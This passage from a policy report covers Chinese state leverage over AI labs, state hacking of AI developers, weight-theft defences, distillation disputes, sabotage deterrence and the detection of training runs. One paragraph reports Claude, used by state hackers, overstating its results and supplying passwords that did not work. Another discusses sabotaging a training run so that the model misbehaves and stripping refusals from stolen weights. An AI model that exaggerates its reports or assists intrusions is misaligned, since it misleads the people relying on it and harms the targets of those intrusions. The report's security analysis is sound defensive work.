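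DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported that China's national AI fund put in around $150 million. That would buy only about 0.3 per cent of the company. The fund had earlier planned to lead the round.

Most investors in DeepSeek had to put their money into a partnership run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and received no voting rights. The state fund was the only exception, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Tencent, a much larger backer, got no exemption. But Liang kept control, and he told investors that he would keep doing basic research and publishing models openly.

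The state's role in DeepSeek has probably grown since then. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported in October that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined a second funding round of nearly $16 billion.

Local governments also help companies pay for computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. These subsidies, along with official scrutiny of Nvidia chips, push developers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. DeepSeek has helped Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run powerful models.

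The Cairo Review expects much of Beijing's control to come through this kind of infrastructure. The government's latest five-year plan provides for the state to buy and lease computing power, for national monitoring of its use, and for evaluation of models. A lab that trains on state-supported machines may find it hard to refuse an official's suggestion, even if no law requires it to comply.

### Permission to travel

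Beijing has begun to restrict AI researchers' travel to keep expertise at home. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. That year the authorities also advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal.

By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. In September 2026 *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, in The Business Times, reported that spouses and children of some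 AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. It is unclear how many people either rule covers.

State employees have faced similar restrictions for years. The authorities collect their passports for "safekeeping", a practice that has spread from senior officials to schoolteachers and hospital staff (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The law also lets officials stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving the country.

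A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 adds a ground for exit bans that applies more directly to AI researchers. Under article 4 of the text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the Commerce Ministry and other central departments can bar a citizen from leaving if he has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The department must give him written reasons and tell him how to seek redress, but not if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might first learn of the ban at the airport.

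Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at a Chinese firm, read this power narrowly. They point out that it requires a violation, so officials can't use it against someone merely because he works in AI, and the regulation does not create a general system of exit approval. They also note that the regulation sets no fixed limit on how long such a ban can last.

Their reading fits the text, but it makes the reported approval scheme harder to explain, because the people on that list had apparently broken no rule. Officials may be relying on the older law's vague wording, or simply on the companies' willingness to enforce an instruction. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that outsiders will understand the new powers only once there are cases. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, had found no implementing rules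 and no reported use of the technology provision by 6 November.

Travel limits can protect secrets, but they also do some harm to the companies that hold them. Chinese researchers learn from colleagues abroad, and a young engineer who expects to need permission to travel later may emigrate now.

### Exporting a model

China has its own system of technology export licences. The government keeps a catalogue that divides sensitive technologies into those nobody may export and those that need a licence. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company first asks the provincial commerce department for approval to negotiate. It applies for the licence itself after signing a contract, so officials can stop a deal at either stage.

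In August 2020, Beijing used the catalogue against the first Trump administration's attempt to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. The Commerce Ministry added technology for personalised recommendations, which TikTok uses to choose videos, so a buyer could no longer get the algorithm without Chinese approval.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access to AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made officials more eager to protect Chinese ones.

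On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft update to the catalogue that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents meant for uses such as defence. Models with certain abilities, or with more than two trillion parameters, might need a licence.

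At 2.8 trillion, Kimi K3 is above that line, but Moonshot AI can't recall the weights it has already published. It is unclear whether releasing weights for free download in future would count as an export. China's technology trade regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a company that posts weights online for anyone to use may be doing none of these. If officials did treat publication as an export, they could stop the largest Chinese models from spreading abroad. But they would give up one of the main attractions of Chinese AI, which is that foreign companies can run it on their own machines without depending on Washington or Beijing.

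### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Manus case shows how far these powers can reach. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. On 29 December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

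Meta's purchase of Manus was formally an American company buying a Singaporean one, as the legal publisher Chambers points out. China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal. According to the Financial Times, the authorities stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)). The public announcement was one line long, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

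The office acted under rules on foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Its decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). The rules cover direct and indirect investment inside China, so Beijing's claim to jurisdiction presumably depended on the company's Chinese origins and remaining assets there. Neither side could test that claim in a Chinese court, because the foreign investment law makes these decisions final.

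The deal was difficult to undo because Meta had already built Manus technology into its own systems and the sellers had received their money. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* reported that Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

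Meta had reasons not to ignore the Chinese government's order, even though that government has long blocked Facebook. Chinese advertisers supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024, two founders were reportedly stuck in China, and former shareholders such as Tencent were planning to cooperate with Beijing.

Manus became independent again on 1 September. It then began hiring a team to make products for the Chinese market, which it had previously abandoned (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*). In October it raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, at a reported valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. The two founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

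The founders ended up with a more valuable company and, apparently, their freedom to travel. Beijing kept the technology out of American ownership without taking over the company. But it can't be sure it got everything back, because Meta's engineers had four months to study how Manus worked.

The government has also tried to prevent another such sale. In April regulators reportedly told Moonshot AI, StepFun and other companies to refuse American investment unless they had approval (AsiaOne, *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*). New rules on outbound investment then gave the government power to review transfers of assets abroad, order investors to sell shares, and fine them (The Jerusalem Post). The rules also mention staff working abroad and cross-border technical training (Washinmura, *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on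 Outbound Investment*, 2026). A start-up that moved to Singapore today would therefore have more trouble taking its engineers along.

### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

The Chinese state can act even faster against a company at home. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai criticising financial regulators. Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group was about to raise roughly $37 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

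Regulators had reason to worry about Ant, because it arranged huge numbers of loans while banks put up most of the money. But officials had approved its share sale only weeks earlier, so investors concluded that the government could withdraw approval suddenly.

In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. That summer regulators opened a security review of Didi two days after it listed in New York, and soon removed it from Chinese app stores. In July the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit from teaching school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people.

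The campaign contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in the market value of Chinese technology companies. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 per cent between October 2020 and October 2022. SoftBank, the Japanese group that was then Alibaba's largest shareholder, said in August 2021 that it would wait for clearer rules before investing much more in China. Strict pandemic controls, a property slump and American restrictions also deterred investors, so nobody can say exactly how much of the loss the campaign caused.

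By 2022 the leadership was promising to support these companies again. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of business leaders that included Ma and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, and that spring China passed a law promoting the private economy.

### How freely Beijing can use these powers

Many people in Washington assume that China's government could take over or close any AI lab whenever it liked, and they are probably right about closing one. Regulators could withdraw a chatbot's registration, cut off the lab's computing power or bar its founders from leaving the country, and judges would be unlikely to stop them. The Ant and Manus cases suggest that neither a company's size nor a foreign address offers much protection once the leadership decides to act.

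But Beijing needs these labs if China is to keep pace with the United States. The Cairo Review points out that the labs depend on young engineers and fierce competition between cities, which a takeover could disrupt. Officials seem to understand this. They softened the 2023 measures, let Liang keep control of DeepSeek, and let the Manus founders return to running their company from abroad.

The travel limits and investment rules of 2026 suggest that this restraint is already weakening. As Chinese models get closer to the best American ones, the government has more to lose from a leak and may see less to gain from leaving the labs alone. The Cairo Review lists events that could lead to harsher control, including a crisis over Taiwan, a serious accident and a vital lab resisting state guidance. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access for the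 government and control over computing power, while leaving the labs in private hands.

The damage from heavier control might take years to show. Officials can see at once when they have kept an engineer in China, but they won't know about students abroad who decide not to return.

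## State hacking of AI developers

Travel limits can keep an engineer in China, but an intruder can still copy the engineer's files from abroad. Agencies of both the United States and China break into foreign networks with their own government's permission. A developer's legal rights therefore give it little protection against a foreign state. Its safety depends on how capable the intruders are and how well it guards its systems.

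### What an intruder can get

Research secrets may be easier to steal than a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The hacker got in early in 2023 but didn't reach the systems on which the company builds its models. Even informal discussion of failed experiments, however, could help a rival avoid expensive mistakes.

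Stolen weights are worth more to a state that can't train an equally good model itself. RAND (2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. The state also needs the model's architecture, which it may be able to work out from the weights. It can then use the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train it to stop refusing requests.

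There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's weights. Leading models have leaked, including one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024, but in both cases the leaker seems to have had permission to use the model.

A third possibility is that an intruder sabotages a training run, either by interrupting it or by damaging it subtly so that the model turns out weaker or misbehaves in certain situations. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Training runs are long and often go wrong, so engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a crude interruption may set them back only hours or days.

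### American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission, but exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work. The NSA can therefore break into a Chinese laboratory under Executive Order 12333. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, can disrupt or damage foreign systems, and Congress confirmed in 2018 that it could do so secretly outside a war. The Pentagon must tell the armed services committees about sensitive operations within 48 hours. If the CIA carried out such sabotage as a covert action, the president would first have to approve it in a written finding.

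The United States has hacked a Chinese technology company before. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers in Shenzhen and collected executives' emails and technical information about its products. American officials said they did not steal secrets to help American companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack for commercial advantage. That promise gives AI developers little protection, because a state can nearly always find a military reason to want a frontier model.

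The FBI needs a warrant to hack computers in the United States. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure once let judges approve most searches only in their own district. Since December 2016, it has also let them approve remote searches elsewhere if a suspect has hidden a computer's location, or if the case involves hacked computers in at least five districts. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had used this kind of warrant to delete Chinese malware called PlugX from about 4,250 American computers. The FBI could do the same on an AI developer's servers without asking the company first. But this kind of warrant, like an ordinary search warrant, wouldn't entitle the NSA to run the developer's model.

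### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

Intruders often rely on a *zero-day vulnerability*, a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. An agency that finds one has to choose between using it and getting it fixed, because the same flaw may leave American hospitals and AI developers open to attack.

The US government decides whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. They weigh how useful the flaw is for spying against how much harm it could do if someone else found it. If they keep it secret, they normally review the decision every year. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but it is only executive policy, and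 it has exceptions, including some flaws that agencies buy under confidentiality agreements.

In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process. Ten of them had come before the board in earlier years, so agencies had presumably kept them for a time. The government did not say how many it still held. When an agency keeps a flaw secret, others may end up exploiting it. The NSA is reported to have used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before someone stole and published its tool for exploiting the flaw. In 2017 the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect some 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

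Since September 2021, China has required anyone who makes or sells software or network equipment there to report security flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Independent researchers are encouraged but not required to report flaws. They need official approval to publish a flaw before a fix is ready, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

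In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares its reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. They could not document how often hackers have used flaws passed along this way, though the state doesn't need many. Two days is rarely long enough to write a fix and get customers to install it, so the Ministry of State Security could learn of a flaw while nearly every user was still exposed.

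Officials take these reports seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it hadn't told the ministry promptly. It isn't obvious that the 48-hour duty applied, since Alibaba hadn't written Log4j.

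There would be similar uncertainty if a Chinese developer's model found thousands of flaws in foreign software. The text doesn't clearly require the developer to report them, but after the Log4j case its managers probably would.

### Contractors and telephone companies

Article 10 of China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies use "necessary" means at home and abroad but does not list them. The agencies buy much of their hacking from private companies.

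In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a hacking contractor based in Shanghai, including contracts, price lists and employee chats. i-Soon's customers included the police, the Ministry of State Security and the army. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two police officers. They alleged that i-Soon had worked with at least 43 state security and police offices and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. They also alleged that it sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

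That practice gives a contractor who thinks an AI laboratory's code will sell a reason to steal it before any official asks, and Beijing can more easily deny ordering the theft. The charges also show how little American criminal law can do about hackers in China. Prosecutors can name them and make it risky for them to travel abroad, but China won't hand them over.

Another group, which American officials call Salt Typhoon and link to the Ministry of State Security, broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. It took large numbers of call records and reached the systems that the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 affected organisations in the United States. China denies involvement. No public evidence shows that Salt Typhoon went after AI developers, but stolen call records could show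 whom a developer's executives were calling without anyone breaking into the developer's own network.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study examined how to protect a model's weights from increasingly capable thieves. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including digital attacks, bribery, placing a spy in a job and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop one class of attacker and any less capable ones.

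| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights and outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
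| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network cut off from the outside world, except for production use |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much the attacking state wants the model. RAND thought that the leading cyber powers could run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but top-priority operations only a handful of times. It judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

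The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no defence could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit weight access to a few dozen people. Secrecy makes such disputes hard to settle. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

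RAND mainly considered foreign thieves. It warned that a developer would find it much harder to protect itself if its own country's intelligence services targeted domestic companies. A private lab in Hangzhou might keep the NSA out, but it could hardly use the same guards and locked doors against China's Ministry of State Security.

### What developers claimed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it launched a model that it thought might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. It aimed these controls primarily at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, so it wasn't claiming to stop the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security.

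Other developers probably had similar gaps. The speaker in an undated talk called *Security* said that researchers still sometimes kept model weights on their laptops, which falls short of SL2, though he expected the practice to become rarer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes 43 controls for reaching the top level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers must plan them years in advance. If that timetable is realistic, a determined state will probably be able to steal the best models for several more years.

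Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

### Slowing a theft

One defence is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. It relies on a frontier model's weights being much larger than almost anything else that needs to leave a secure computer. An intruder could copy one terabyte of weights in about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, but would need about 1,000 days if the computers could send out only one gigabyte a day in total.

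The real margin is smaller because models often work well with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size. The theft would then take about 100 days, which still gives the security team time to notice, and the model may be out of date by the end.

RAND suggested giving each of up to 50 researchers a monthly quota of one gigabyte. A thief using one researcher's account would need 83 years to copy the terabyte. Using all 50 accounts would take 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the data was enough. A quota therefore works only if the developer also limits how many people have one.

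Experts argued heatedly over this limit on outgoing data. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and barely affected legitimate users, while others said it was ineffective and would badly disrupt their work. The disruption depends on where the developer applies the limit. A chatbot that sends 100 million answers a day, at two kilobytes each, sends out 200 gigabytes of text, so a one-gigabyte limit would shut it down. The developer would need another way to ensure that only answers could leave. The limit suits research computers better, and Anthropic had introduced an early version by May 2025.

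A limit on how much data can leave the network doesn't protect a new training method, which might fit in one email. It also fails if a thief can carry out a disk holding the data.

### Distillation

A rival can distill a developer's model, which means training another model on its answers, without entering the developer's network. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

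Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of illicitly distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said they broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate, and bases the distinction on the false accounts and the scale.

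Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then made a similar accusation in a White House memorandum. TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'* reported that he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. (CISA is the civilian agency responsible for protecting American networks.) The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The companies allegedly sent their requests through "transfer stations",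 grey-market middlemen who conceal where requests come from.

The advisory describes specific methods but doesn't publish the underlying evidence, and some of its details are odd. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but their dates can't all be right.

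They also claim only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered or paid for them. On the public evidence, the companies were breaking a supplier's rules for their own benefit, perhaps with Beijing's tolerance.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and China's foreign ministry said Chinese AI reflected the country's own scientific strength. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and addition to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

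The agencies' advice to developers could work faster than sanctions. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies recommended checking customers' identities more carefully and looking for accounts that never go idle. They also suggested quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers or a weaker model. That would be unfair to legitimate customers with unusual habits, who might unknowingly rely on the worse answers.

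### Hacking with AI

In September 2025, Anthropic caught Chinese state hackers using Claude, and it later published an unusually detailed account of the attacks. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions per target. Only a few of the roughly thirty attacks succeeded. Claude's reports to the hackers exaggerated its results and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence needed to verify its account.

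Later models are better at finding flaws, and the NSA has wanted to use them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Two sources confirmed that the NSA used the model, but Axios couldn't establish how. Most other organisations with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

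In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Several outlets repeated the story, all relying on that report, which cited "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says the engineers were teaching officials to use the model and building custom applications. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Mythos could be used to break into Chinese or Iranian networks, and it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

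There is good evidence that the NSA has used Mythos, and it is plausible that the agency has used it for attack. No public first-hand account shows the model breaking into a particular Chinese network, so claims that it has go beyond the evidence.

If models like Mythos can find serious flaws cheaply, RAND's security levels may already be out of date. RAND classed attackers by what they could do in 2024, when few could draw on a large stock of zero-days. A developer might now need SL4 defences to keep out a criminal group with such a model. Defenders can use the same models to fix their software first, but they have to find and patch every important flaw, while an intruder may need only one. The advantage will probably go to whoever gets the best model first, which gives states another reason to steal one.

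*Dark models* (Lee 2026) argues that AI is also making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. Anthropic caught the 2025 group because the group was using Anthropic's service. When hackers run an openly published model on their own machines, its developer has no record of what they do.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that hacking could help keep the peace. Their concern was superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In their view, a state that built it alone might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it, so rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project first. Sabotage is also much easier than building such a system. If every government expects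 sabotage, none will gain by racing ahead. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described the world.

The threats range from covert hacking through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents, including the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence of mutual deterrence, because in each case the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The paper also mentions American cyber sabotage against North Korea, which went on to expand its arsenal.

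In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, the second is that it will then attack seriously enough to delay American work by at least six months, and the third is that the United States will back down. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier claims are true, so the probability of all three is about 25 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, but an argument with three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely overall.

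AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state can't deter a project it doesn't notice. Spies may find a huge data centre and still miss a new method that makes much better use of it. There is also no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. The United States could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Delaney replies that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

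A developer that improves its security, moves its training underground or spreads it over many sites becomes harder to sabotage, which could weaken deterrence. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated and easy to damage, and that China might only have to claim it had planted malicious code to make American generals distrust their own models. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence will depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Delaney observes that someone who wants MAIM to work might even advise developers not to aim for SL5. That would also make their weights easier for a rival or a criminal to steal, and the deterrent might still fail.

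The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. Cyberattacks between rivals are routine, but a missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the threatened response ranges from disrupting the project to attacks that have nothing to do with AI. Attacks unrelated to AI would punish the rival rather than just stop it from succeeding, giving it more reason to retaliate. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

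Supporters answer in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the danger comes from superintelligence itself. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, so the rivals would be tempted to attack even without a doctrine for doing so. This is a good reason for governments to discuss limits before a crisis, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage reliable.

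Hacking is also hard to use as a threat. A country can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it shows a rival that it can break into a training cluster, the rival will fix the vulnerability. If it keeps the vulnerability secret, the rival may not believe the threat. If states come to fear each other's AI projects, they can therefore expect a lot of covert sabotage, but probably not a stable standoff like the one nuclear weapons produced.

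## Detecting large training runs from chips, power and data centres

A government that wants to regulate or sabotage a frontier training run first has to know about it. A large run takes many scarce chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that are hard to hide, so the government may not need a spy inside the developer to find it.

### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 5×10^26 operations, five times the old American reporting threshold, in 100 days. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 per cent of that speed.

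A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip would complete about 3.46×10^21 operations. A run of 5×10^26 operations would therefore need about 145,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost more than $4 billion. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The run would need about 200 megawatts, about as much as 165,000 American homes use on average.

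These numbers depend on the assumptions. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 40,000 chips and 55 megawatts, but its model might be out of date by the end. Using chips twice as fast would halve the number needed but not the total power, because faster chips usually each draw more power.

### What outsiders can see

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | New buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
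| Grid and permit records | Planned power supply, generators and construction dates | Actual use, and power that the site generates without a permit |
| Chip sales and customs data | How many chips a buyer ordered and where they first went | Resale and smuggling |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | The real customer behind a front company, and often the work itself |
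| Insiders | What the developer is training and why | Anything they don't know or won't tell |

Investigators can use one of these sources to correct another. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sought a permit for 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Campaigners had the site photographed from the air with a thermal camera that April, and the pictures showed 33 turbines giving off heat. Grid records would not have included this electricity because xAI generated it on site.

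Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the power of large data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's records of data centres and chip owners.

An analyst who combined all the outside records might learn that a site has 145,000 chips and uses them heavily, but she still couldn't tell whether they were training one large model, training twenty smaller ones or answering customers' questions. An employee could tell her, but few employees have much reason to. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, but the bill offers nothing for information about a lawful training run.

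### Reporting rules that Washington dropped

In January 2024, the Commerce Department began requiring reports on large training runs under President Biden's 2023 order. The requirement lasted about a year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that an ongoing requirement like this was unusual, and that Commerce had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

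The order's threshold for owners of computing clusters was 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre. The 145,000 chips in the example would have exceeded it at one site but not if split equally between two, though the developer would still have had to report the run.

In January 2024 Commerce proposed a second rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce never finalized this rule either, and with the 2023 order revoked, no federal rule requires American developers to report training runs in the United States.

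### Renting chips abroad

The US Commerce Department now uses export controls to limit some cloud customers' access to advanced chips. Chinese companies can't legally buy the best American chips, but some have rented them in countries such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

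The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need more than fifty years to complete the example run. But DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover some useful models.

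A customer can't avoid the rule by renting 500 chips in each of several places, because Commerce adds up the capacity of data centres that share work. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company. Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, and keep the records (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to assume the worst.

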